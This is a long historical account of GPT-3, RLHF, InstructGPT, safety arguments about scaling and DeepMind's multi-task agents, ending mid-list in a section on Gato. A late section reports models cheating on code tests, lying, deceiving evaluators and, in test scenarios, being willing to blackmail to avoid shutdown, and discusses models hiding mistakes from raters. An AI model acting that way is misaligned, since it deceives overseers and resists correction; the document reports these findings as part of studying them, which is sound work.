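OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web, with some books and Wikipedia (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). The power law relating a model's loss to its training compute held for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations.

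Brown and colleagues were mainly interested in what the model could do with its weights frozen. A user writes a *prompt*, the text that the model continues, and can include examples of the task in it. They compared prompts with an instruction but no examples (*zero-shot*), with one example (*one-shot*), and with as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100 (*few-shot*).

The LAMBADA test shows why the examples help. The right answer is always the last word of a sentence, but a language model has no way to know that, so it may predict a word that continues the sentence instead. Brown and colleagues put a few completed fill-in-the-blank sentences in the prompt, such as one in which Alice goes to visit her friend and the blank is "Bob". GPT-3 learned from these to give exactly one word, and its accuracy rose from 76% to 86%. The ability to use a prompt in this way came with size, as the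 same examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points.

These are some of GPT-3's scores, in percent:

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 83.2 | 84.7 | 87.7 | 91.8 |
| HellaSwag (likely endings) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
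| WebQuestions (facts) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |

GPT-3 lost to the best earlier system on four of these six tests. But most of those systems had trained on the task, and the ones in the three question-answering rows could also search a collection of documents. GPT-3 used the same weights for all six tests, and within language it was a generalist by the strict definition. It could also do three-digit arithmetic, unscramble words, and write short news articles that people had trouble telling from human ones.

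LAMBADA had also become a small test case in an argument about scale. Other researchers had noticed that a recent doubling of model size improved the record by only 1.5 points, and concluded that making hardware and data ever larger was "not the path forward". GPT-3's result was evidence against that conclusion. Size wasn't the whole reason for the result, though, since a version with 2.7 billion parameters, given examples in its prompt, beat the previous record holder, which had 17 billion.

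Some of GPT-3's scores may be inflated, because it was trained on so much of the web that its training data included parts of some tests. Brown and colleagues tried to remove the overlaps before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They estimated that the effect was small on most tests and marked or left out the results they distrusted. They left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. The distinction matters a great deal to a lab that wants AGI, though perhaps not to a customer with an ordinary task.

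GPT-2 had made it plausible that a language model could learn tasks on its own. After GPT-3, it was reasonable to think that one model could replace many task-specific datasets, and that a user could give it a new task by typing. Amodei remembers being most surprised that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs. By his estimate, Python made up between 0.1% and 1% of the training text, and nobody had made a special effort to include it.

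### What the compute bought

The formula 6 × N × D puts GPT-3's training at about 3.15 × 10^23 calculations. That is about 3,650 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a whole day. OpenAI now had two very large projects to compare:

| | OpenAI Five | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 159 million | 175 billion |
| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | 770 | about 3,650 |
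| Source of data | Self-play | Existing text |
| Result | Beat the world champions at a reduced version of Dota 2 | Scores from poor to record-breaking on dozens of language tests |

GPT-3 took almost five times as much compute as Berner and colleagues reported for OpenAI Five, but their figure covers only about 30% of OpenAI Five's cost because it leaves out generating the games the system learned from. GPT-3's text already existed, so nearly all its compute went into learning. Converted at the same rate, OpenAI Five's full cost would be equivalent to about 2,600 petaflop/s-days, which makes the two projects much closer in size.

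The results are also hard to compare. OpenAI Five played Dota 2 better than any human team, while GPT-3 was mediocre at most tasks, so Dota was the better demonstration of superhuman skill. But to teach the Dota system a second skill, OpenAI would have had to find another simulator and another reward and start training again, whereas a user could give GPT-3 a new task by writing a different prompt.

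### "The Bitter Lesson"

A month after GPT-2 came out, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that people often cite in support of scaling. Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He wrote that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a problem into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then stalls, and a simpler method that makes better use of cheap computing eventually overtakes their system.

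Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, the researchers who had tried to capture human understanding lost to massive search, and they took the defeat badly. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computing is available. He thought researchers should build in the ability to discover things, not what people have already discovered.

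"The Bitter Lesson" fits AlphaZero very well. It never mentions language models, let alone favours them over game-playing agents. OpenAI Five and GPT-3 both used general learning methods at enormous scale, so the essay can't explain why OpenAI chose one approach over the other.

The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that general methods plus computing keep winning, but asks how many problems are similar enough to the ones that search and learning have solved. Among OpenAI's own projects, learning scaled well in Dota, where a simulator could produce endless practice, and in language, where people had already written the data. It worked much less well for the robot hand, which had neither a perfect simulator nor a large store of recorded experience.

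Sutton himself called language models a dead end for AGI in a September 2025 interview (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Richard Sutton*, 2025), arguing that they can't keep learning on the job. He also objected that they depend on human data, which doesn't grow with computing power. On this view, GPT-3 is an example of what his essay warned about, because its knowledge came from people.

The host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied a week later in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He granted several of the criticisms but argued that imitating people and learning from experience work well together. Fossil fuels will run out too, he said, but using them didn't lead civilization to a dead end. DeepMind's Go programs give both Patel and Sutton some support, since AlphaGo built on human games and AlphaGo Zero did without them. But AlphaGo Zero could learn from games with a clear winner,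 and most of what people do with language has no equivalent.

### Why OpenAI closed its robotics team

OpenAI stopped its robotics research in October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper. Outsiders learned of this only in July 2021, when Zaremba mentioned it on a podcast, so the explanations for the decision date from soon after it was made.

Zaremba's main reason was the shortage of data in robotics. In remarks reported by VentureBeat, he said OpenAI could make "gigantic progress" wherever it had data, and that many other fields had plenty. He had also changed his mind about where ability comes from. He now believed that pretraining gave models "100 times cheaper 'IQ points'", and that other techniques might follow.

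The factor of 100 is a figure of speech, since no scale exists for measuring a robot hand's intelligence, but the comparison is reasonable. OpenAI had trained the hand for the equivalent of 13,000 years in simulation to learn one skill with one object, while GPT-3 learned from text that people had written for their own purposes and posted on the web.

Zaremba still believed in the approach. He said the decision to abandon robotics research had been hard, and that a robotics company would probably have continued. But OpenAI's goal was AGI, and he thought some components needed for that were missing. According to *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021), he thought powerful video models might eventually supply what robots lacked, but these needed far more compute than text models.

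In its statement, the company instead emphasised that other approaches, such as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), led to faster progress in its reinforcement learning research. In RLHF, a system learns what to aim for from people's comparisons of its outputs. OpenAI's safety researchers were already using it on language models. Zaremba's account of the closure as a choice in favour of pretraining is compatible with the company's account of it as a choice between kinds of reinforcement learning, since RLHF worked best on a model that had already learned a lot from text.

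VentureBeat suggested that money was another reason OpenAI closed its robotics team, noting that Honda had retired its Asimo robot and that Boston Dynamics had changed owners several times. Neither Zaremba nor OpenAI gave this reason, but OpenAI had investors by then and had begun selling access to GPT-3 four months before the closure.

### One model for many customers

On 11 June 2020, OpenAI announced its first commercial product, an *API* (application programming interface) through which other companies' software could send text to its models and get text back. Most AI products at the time did one job, but customers could adapt this one to their own tasks by writing a prompt or, in some cases, by fine-tuning.

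OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of releasing the models for anyone to download:

- The income would help pay for its research, including its work on safety and policy.
- The models were so large that few companies could run them, so an API would let smaller businesses use them too.
- If somebody misused a model, OpenAI could cut off their access, which it couldn't do once people had their own copies.

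The second and third reasons are for offering the model through an API rather than as a download. Only the first explains why OpenAI wanted a product at all, and it follows directly from the worry about money that had led to the capped-profit company. As part of Microsoft's 2019 investment, OpenAI had also agreed to license some of its technology to Microsoft and to train and run its models on Microsoft's cloud. Later in 2020, Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3.

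A general model suits this kind of business because its training costs the same however many customers use it. By 2021, more than 300 apps were using GPT-3. Divided equally among them, its training compute comes to about 12 petaflop/s-days per app, less than a sixtieth of what OpenAI Five took. A company selling specialized models would have to collect data and train again for each new kind of customer, and it could do that only for customers who would pay enough to cover the cost.

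Running the model also takes compute, and the amount grows with use. Producing a token takes about 2 calculations per parameter, while training takes about 6 per token, so training GPT-3 took as much compute as producing 900 billion tokens. In 2021, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 was generating 4.5 billion words a day, or roughly 6 billion tokens. At that rate, about five months of customer use would take as much compute as training did. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the compute used to read prompts and assumes that the full-size model wrote every word, but it shows how quickly a popular general model can spread its training cost over a large amount of paid work.

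Prompting GPT-3 wasn't enough for some customers. For programmers, OpenAI fine-tuned a version of it on billions of lines of public code to make Codex, which powered GitHub's Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Codex was more specialised than GPT-3, but OpenAI didn't have to train it on English from scratch.

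## 2017–2026: Safety arguments for and against the language-model route

OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) together in 2017 as safety research, first using it on games and simulated robots. OpenAI then applied it to language models, where it also proved commercially valuable, and cited it when closing its robotics team. Some of the people who did this work say that safety was one reason to build large language models, while critics say the work sped up a dangerous race.

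### Learning a reward from people's choices

A reinforcement learning agent needs a reward, and it is hard to write one for a task like scrambling an egg. The agent can exploit a carelessly written reward, as OpenAI's agent did in a boat-racing game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had the agent learn its reward from people's preferences instead. The team included Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Legg at DeepMind.

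Their method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more reward from a second network, the *reward model*.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
3. Training adjusts the reward model to fit the choices people have made so far.

The reward model predicts people's choices with this formula:

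P(A beats B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

R(A) is the total reward the model gives clip A. The gap between R(A) and R(B) predicts which clip a person will choose, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts the winner. The loss is −ln(P), where P is the probability the model gave the chosen clip. If R(A) is 2 and R(B) is 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person will pick A. The loss is 0.31 if they pick A and 1.31 if they pick B. In the second case, training raises R(B) and lowers R(A).

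On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the real reward. Results were mixed on the seven Atari games from DeepMind's 2013 paper, with 5,500 comparisons for each game. In the racing game Enduro, the same algorithm did better when trained on people's choices than on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

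The most impressive result was a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. A person can recognise a good backflip without being able to do one or write a formula for it.

The reward model is reliable only for behavior similar to what people have judged. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the agent changes.

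### Why OpenAI moved the method to language

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They gave two kinds of reasons for choosing language.

One reason to train language models with human feedback was that it would make them more capable. Automatic scores for summaries and translations are poor substitutes for human judgment, and it is hard even to define the goal of a conversation without the person taking part in it.

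The other reason was safety. People use words to express complicated ideas about what they value, so an agent that has to learn those values will probably need language. Several proposals for supervising very capable AI also depend on conversation. In one, called *debate*, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge a question that is too hard for the person to answer alone. Ziegler and colleagues thought language models were probably not ready to carry out such proposals in full, and described their work as a step towards them.

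Moving to language required one important addition, because a language model can find nonsense that the reward model happens to rate highly. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R = r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π is the probability the fine-tuned model gives that response, and ρ is the probability the original model gave it. With β = 0.1, a response that has become 100 times more likely receives a penalty of 0.46 points. When the team removed the penalty, the model meant to write cheerful fiction produced strings like "easily easily easily".

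With the penalty, 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach the model to continue stories in a cheerful style, and 88% of the time raters preferred its text to the original model's. The model probably needed so little data because it already represented sentiment, as did the network OpenAI trained on reviews in 2017.

The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Raters still preferred its news summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time. The copied summaries were at least accurate, with 29 of 30 containing no false statements, compared with 19 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. But the model had learned what the raters rewarded, which wasn't quite what the researchers wanted. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that many raters were just checking for copying because it was quick.

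A single programming error made the method work in reverse. It flipped the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so the model still wrote fluent English but was trained to produce the text people would rate lowest. Because the instructions told raters to mark down sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

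### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into a general assistant called InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned to predict web pages, so it might respond to a question with more questions. About 40 contractors supplied the data for a three-stage fix:

1. They wrote good responses to prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
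2. For another 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairs, and a reward model trained on these pairs with essentially the 2017 loss.
3. The model then wrote responses to 31,000 prompts and learned from the reward model's scores, using PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI's Dota players and robot hand.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. The final training of the largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

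InstructGPT also followed some instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, though its fine-tuning data contained very little of either. In the 2017 experiments, each Atari game needed its own 5,500 comparisons. This contrast is the best early evidence that a pretrained model needs much less training on what people want.

The method's strengths and weaknesses both came from training on human preferences. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and offered several theories. It also hedged too much, which the researchers suspected came from telling raters to reward humility. It usually followed harmful instructions, and when asked to be offensive it was more offensive than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves,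 and did not claim to have captured "human values". The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

### Were GPT-2 and GPT-3 built for safety?

Amodei led the GPT-3 project before leaving OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. In a recorded conversation among the founders that Anthropic later published, he said that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing models "weren't smart enough" for it. The founders also recalled a common fear at the time that AI might become very powerful without understanding human values or even being able to communicate with people. A language model would at least have to absorb some of what people take for granted. The founders said that OpenAI's safety team did some of the scaling research because it wanted to forecast progress and have its warnings taken seriously.

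Amodei gave a similar account in a later interview, saying that RLHF hadn't worked on models the size of GPT-1 (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*).

Papers from the time support part of Amodei's account. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues, including Amodei, gave safety reasons for working on language. Their model's failures also fit his account, since its summaries could be natural or accurate but were rarely both.

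Safety was probably a real motive for some of the people scaling these models, but it was not "the whole reason", because OpenAI had other reasons that would have been sufficient. The GPT-2 paper presented the model as a step from narrow experts to competent generalists, and OpenAI announced a commercial product based on GPT-3 within weeks of describing it. There was also no sharp size threshold for reward learning to work. Ziegler and colleagues got it to work on a model with 124 million parameters, about the size of GPT-1, although the task was only to write positive text and a program stood in for the human raters. The InstructGPT version that beat GPT-3 was slightly smaller than the largest GPT-2, though it learned from a reward model with 6 billion parameters.

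### Leike's case for starting with language

Jan Leike worked on the 2017 paper at DeepMind and later led research at OpenAI on *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. In a December 2022 essay, reproduced in part in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*, he wrote that AGI had once seemed likely to come from agents trained from scratch in many games. These agents would pursue simple goals, such as surviving or winning, and would know little about human values, which developers would have to teach them from the beginning.

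He expanded on this in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, using OpenAI's Universe as an example of the older route. He said agents trained there might have become very clever without learning how people think about morality. A language model, he argued, can already explain what a given moral philosophy would recommend, people can tell it what they want in words, and a fairly small amount of fine-tuning changes its behavior a lot. He added that InstructGPT had worked much better than he had ever hoped.

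Leike also wanted to use language models for alignment research, which a Go program couldn't do, however strong it was. People would need to align only a system about as good at the research as they were, and that system could help align the next one.

The long-standing objection is that a system can know what people value without caring about it. The accident with the flipped sign is a small example, since the model used what it had learned about people's preferences to write what they liked least. Leike accepted much of this, saying in the interview that a model that wants to help and one that only pretends to will look exactly the same while people are watching.

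He also said that RLHF would not scale, because it assumes people can tell a good response from a bad one. It trains a model to avoid mistakes that people would find, so the model may learn to hide its mistakes instead of avoiding them. He hoped to get around this by having AI help people judge responses. For example, a person who can't find every bug in a large program can still check a bug that an assistant points out.

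### The case for many bounded systems

General knowledge may make a system easier to instruct, but it also gives the system more ways to cause trouble. AlphaZero is far better than people at chess, but it can't lie to its developers because it can only choose moves in a game.

The engineer Eric Drexler made the fullest case for building on this kind of limitation in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that very advanced AI could take the form of many services, each with a defined task and limited time and resources, instead of one agent with its own goals. One service might design a bridge, another might check the design for weaknesses, and people would decide whether to build it. The collection would be general because it could develop new services when people needed them.

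Developers can test a bounded service against its task, and one service's failure won't necessarily spread to the others. Separately built services can also catch one another's errors. A reader commenting on a later essay by Leike warned that his plan to automate alignment research may lack this check. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, but thousands of copies of one model may all make the same one.

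Drexler argued that a service with very broad knowledge can be safe if its task is limited. His example was translation, a bounded task that requires such knowledge. By this standard, GPT-3 answering a single prompt is closer to a service than to the kind of agent he warned about. A language model becomes much less like a service when developers let it work for hours, run programs and use the internet.

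Drexler's proposal is weak because it depends on someone keeping the services bounded. Companies save money by using one model for many jobs, and customers will pay for a system that completes a whole project without asking them to approve each step. A system that coordinates hundreds of services would also need much of the general ability that the design was meant to avoid. Narrow systems can still cause harm within their own task. The boat-racing and Pong agents each played only one game, yet their rewards were badly chosen. The case for specialists is strongest when a task has clear limits and its users have no reason to remove them.

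### Did safety researchers speed up the race?

People who cared about safety helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, measured the scaling laws that justified spending more, and developed RLHF. Critics say that this work made AI more powerful and more profitable before anyone knew how to control it. InstructGPT's results support the claim about profit. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF did more to make a model helpful than a hundredfold increase in size, so the method was as useful for selling models as for aligning them. OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT.

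Nobody knows how much later these systems would have arrived otherwise. Google researchers had invented the transformer, and other companies could have scaled it up. Leike said in 2023 that it would probably have been better to release ChatGPT a little later, but that the public was bound to discover language models at some point.

In reply, safety researchers say they need to work on the most capable models. Ouyang and colleagues argued that improving existing systems shows which techniques work, whereas much of the earlier alignment research was abstract or used toy problems. They acknowledged that current models don't have the problems that would arise only in systems smarter than people. Amodei adds that a safety-minded company at the frontier can set standards for others to copy. According to The Decoder, he gave the example of Anthropic's policy of increasing its precautions as its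 models become more capable, which he said helped people at other companies argue for something similar.

The reply is a good reason to study frontier models, since a small model may never show the behavior that worries researchers. It is a weaker reason to build them, because outside evaluators can study a company's models without training their own, although they depend on the company for access. Whether a safety-minded company should build these models therefore depends mostly on whether its influence on competitors outweighs the extra competition it creates, which no experiment has measured.

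### What happened when reinforcement learning came back

In his 2022 argument, Leike contrasted language models with agents that learn to maximise simple scores. From 2024, the labs combined the two by training language models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, often on tasks that software could grade.

The early results were bad. Leike, by then at Anthropic, reviewed them in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on the tests meant to check its code, OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and its o3 lied a lot. In test scenarios, most of the models he discussed were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. In 2025 he was nervous enough to write an internal memo about these problems.

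By January 2026 he was more optimistic than ever. His main evidence came from *automated auditing*, in which one AI system tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another judges the result. On this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released that May, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as well aligned as Opus 4.5. To stop blackmail and similar behavior, Anthropic had added some written examples, practice scenarios and data for its reward models, and the rate of such behavior in tests fell to essentially zero.

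That is good evidence for the part of Leike's argument about knowledge. A language model already understands what good conduct is, so developers can correct it with written examples, which OpenAI's Dota bots couldn't have read. But knowledge of human values makes a model easier to steer toward bad conduct as well as good, and Leike also wrote that it would be "pretty easy" to make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable.

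Leike's evidence has limits. He works for the company whose models improved most in his account, and he called the auditing method very imperfect. Models may also behave better when they can tell they are being tested, though he thought this explained only a small part of the improvement. He still considered the problem unsolved for systems whose work people can't understand. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) similarly argued that models were becoming better aligned, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* presents Leike's optimism alongside an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks the existential risk from misaligned AI would still be about 7% even with international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

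Pretraining gave the models in Leike's review far more knowledge of human values than any game-playing agent had, but it did not ensure that they would act on that knowledge. Some of them still cheated or lied after large-scale reinforcement learning, so starting with a language model did not remove the problem of agents that chase a simple score.

Leike's plan to use language models for alignment research has held up better. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of the code for this research at Anthropic and doing most of the reading of transcripts of models' behavior.

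Leike's idea of having AI help people judge difficult work has made less progress. Developers can still read and understand what today's models write, and he noted that many of Anthropic's methods depend on this ability. Once models do things people can't follow, developers would be trying to raise a score on a test they can't inspect or fully trust. For much of 2025, Anthropic's research on this kind of supervision focused on hard tasks whose results are difficult to judge, and Leike reported that it hadn't got very far.

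## 2018–2022: DeepMind's attempts to train one agent for many tasks

While OpenAI was building its first GPT models, some researchers at DeepMind were trying to train a single network for many tasks, mostly through reinforcement learning. The lab's famous game programs needed a new network for each game. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues wrote in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) that "the learning algorithm is general, but each solution is not".

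One obstacle was the amount of training needed. In 2018, a good method could take a billion frames and several days to learn one game, so learning 57 games at once was impractically slow.

The network also uses the same weights for every game, so learning to chase white dots in one game may make it worse at dodging them in another. Researchers call this *negative transfer*, and they use *positive transfer* for cases where practice at one task improves performance at another.

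Games with large scores also tend to dominate training, because the size of each update depends on the size of the rewards. A network can learn a few high-scoring games and make little progress on the rest.

### IMPALA: enough practice for 57 games

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) addressed the shortage of practice with a system that runs many copies of the games on separate machines. Programs called actors play the games and send their experience to a central learner, which updates the network and sends back new weights. At its fastest, the system processed 250,000 frames a second.

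By the time the learner sees a stretch of play, it has usually changed the policy, so the data is slightly out of date. OpenAI Five had the same problem. IMPALA corrects for it by giving each step a weight:

weight = min(1, π(a) / μ(a))

Here μ(a) is the probability that the actor's older policy gave the action it took, and π(a) is the probability that the current policy gives it. If the older policy chose an action 40% of the time and the current one would choose it 10% of the time, the step counts a quarter as much. On a laser tag task, IMPALA scored 31.3 with its full correction and 5.0 without any.

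DeepMind trained one network on many tasks by assigning different actors to different tasks. The network wasn't told which task it was doing and had to work it out from the screen.

On 30 tasks in a 3D world called DeepMind Lab, one network trained on all the tasks averaged 46.5% of human level, compared with 44.5% for 30 networks that each trained on one task. The difference is small, and nobody had tuned the separate networks to their own tasks. But it suggests that training on some tasks improved performance on others, with the clearest gains in laser tag and tasks involving language.

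Results were much worse on Atari than on the 3D tasks. One network trained on all 57 games had a median score of 59.7% of human level and a mean of 177%, while separate networks with the same amount of practice per game had a mean of 958%. A few very high scores can inflate a mean, but the gap is still large. The 3D tasks all have the same kind of camera and controls, whereas Atari games look different and follow different rules, so less of what a network learns in one game is useful in another.

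### PopArt: making every game count

Hessel and colleagues worked on the problem of unequal scores between games. The average *return*, or total discounted reward, passed 2,500 in *Crazy Climber* but never exceeded 15 in *Bowling*. A 10% error in the network's estimates is therefore 250 points in *Crazy Climber* and 1.5 in *Bowling*, so *Crazy Climber* produces a far larger update.

DQN clipped every gain to +1, but this didn't put games on the same scale, because games that award points more often still have larger returns. A fixed correction for each game wouldn't work either, because returns grow as the agent improves.

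PopArt adjusts the scale during training. It replaces each return G with

(G − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are running estimates of the average and the standard deviation of returns in that game. If μ is 2,500 and σ is 500 in *Crazy Climber*, a return of 3,000 becomes 1. If they are 10 and 2 in *Bowling*, a return of 12 also becomes 1, so the two results have a similar influence on the network.

Changing μ and σ would normally distort the predictions the network has already learned to make. Suppose it outputs 1 for a *Crazy Climber* screen, meaning a return of 3,000, and the estimates then move to μ = 2,600 and σ = 800. The same output would now mean 3,400. PopArt therefore adjusts the last layer at the same time, so the network outputs 0.5, which still means 3,000.

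These are the median scores for one network on all 57 games:

| Rewards used in training | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped, as in DQN | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Original game scores | 0.3% | 107.0% |

Without clipping or PopArt, the network learned nothing on at least half the games. Hessel and colleagues also tried giving IMPALA a separate value estimate for each game without rescaling. It performed slightly worse, so PopArt's benefit came from the rescaling.

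This was the first time a single network had exceeded the human level on the median Atari game. The median doesn't measure how badly the network did on its worst games, and networks trained on a single game still scored much higher. A version of MuZero later reached a median of 731% using the same 200 million frames per game but a separate network for each.

### Agent57: every game, one at a time

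Meanwhile, DeepMind kept improving agents that specialized in a single game. MuZero beat the human baseline on 51 of the 57 Atari games but learned almost nothing on some of the others. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first program to beat the human baseline on all 57.

Agent57 learns a family of 32 policies for a game. Each one maximises a different mix of rewards:

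total reward = game reward + β × novelty reward

The novelty reward is high when the screen looks unlike those the agent has seen, both in the current game and over its whole training. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where DQN never found the first points, the agent now earns a reward for reaching an unfamiliar part of the temple. Policies with a high β explore, while those with a β near zero focus on the score. At the start of each game, a controller picks one of the 32 policies, favoring those that have recently led to high scores.

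The policies also differ in how much they discount the future. In *Skiing*, the reward comes only at the end, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty 1,000 steps away shrinks to almost nothing, but at 0.9999 it keeps 90% of its size. Using 0.9999 for every game made training unstable, so letting the controller choose the discount factor helped.

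Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion to pass it on *Skiing*, or about 41 years of play at normal speed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares Agent57 with a later program, MEME. After a billion frames of *Alien*, MEME scored about 84,000 and Agent57 about 3,100.

Agent57 worked on every game in the set, but DeepMind still trained a new network for each one. The human baseline was also fairly low, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues noted that every program was far from the best possible score in some games.

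### XLand: games that no one had written in advance

Training an agent on a fixed list of games makes it hard to tell whether the agent could learn anything outside the list. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues used software to generate the games instead.

XLand is a simulated 3D world with varying terrain, movable objects and up to three players. The software builds goals from simple relations, such as being near, holding or seeing something. In hide and seek, one player's goal is "see the opponent" and the other's is "don't let the opponent see me". Combining relations with "and", "or" and "not" gives more than 10^37 possible two-player games. The agent receives a picture of the world and a description of its goal. Each game lasts 900 time steps, and the agent earns 1 point for every step in which its goal is met.

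Most randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy to teach an agent much, so the system tests each one first. It keeps a task only if random play does badly on it and the agent does better than random play but seldom scores highly. DeepMind trained five generations of agents this way, and each new generation started by imitating the best agent from the previous one. The first two generations also earned rewards for meeting a goal and then undoing it, which encouraged them to explore.

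The final agent scored on every test task that a person could have solved, although none had appeared in training. Scoring required meeting the goal for only a single time step. On a stricter measure, the agent reached at least 82% of an estimated top score on about nine-tenths of the tasks.

The agent handled some unfamiliar situations impressively. In one test, the target was on a raised floor with no ramp, which could not happen in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent had been looking for a ramp or just moving things around. It also played versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that it had never practiced. But it fell into chasms it couldn't get out of and failed at tasks that required several ramps.

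The agent also showed clear evidence of transfer. On a set of new tasks designed by hand, it reached 39% of the maximum conceivable score without practice and 77% after about half an hour of further training. An agent that started from random weights reached only 9% in the same time.

XLand's agent could handle many kinds of tasks, but only within one simulated world. All its tasks had the same controls, physics and way of describing goals, and nothing in its training would have helped it play *Pong* or answer a question.

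### "Reward is enough"

In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all at DeepMind, argued for this line of research in the paper *Reward is enough*. They proposed that intelligence and its various abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. A squirrel trying to avoid hunger, for example, has to recognise nuts, control its body, remember where it buried its food and deal with thieves. On this view, a lab doesn't need separate methods for perception, memory and social skill, because a sufficiently powerful learner in a rich enough environment would develop them all to earn reward. The four doubted that modelling text alone would produce the full range of human language abilities.

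But a reward can require an ability without giving an agent a practical way to learn it. This happened with DQN in *Montezuma's Revenge* and with agents in XLand, where early training produced no meaningful policy when DeepMind removed both the selection of tasks and the rewards for undoing goals. Silver and his co-authors acknowledged that they could not guarantee how much experience an agent would need.

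Defenders of the thesis that intelligence serves reward can fairly point out that the aids in XLand were general methods, with no built-in knowledge of particular games. But this defense makes the thesis less useful for deciding how to build AGI, because a lab can accept it and still find it much cheaper to start with a model that has learned from human text.

### Gato: one network for 604 tasks

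For its next attempt, DeepMind borrowed a method from language models. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gato, a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters that could use the same weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

Gato handles these tasks by turning everything into one sequence of tokens:

- Text becomes word pieces, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
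- Button presses become whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- Continuous quantities, such as the force at a robot's joint, are scaled and sorted into 1,024 bins, numbered from 32,000 to 33,023.
- Images become patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

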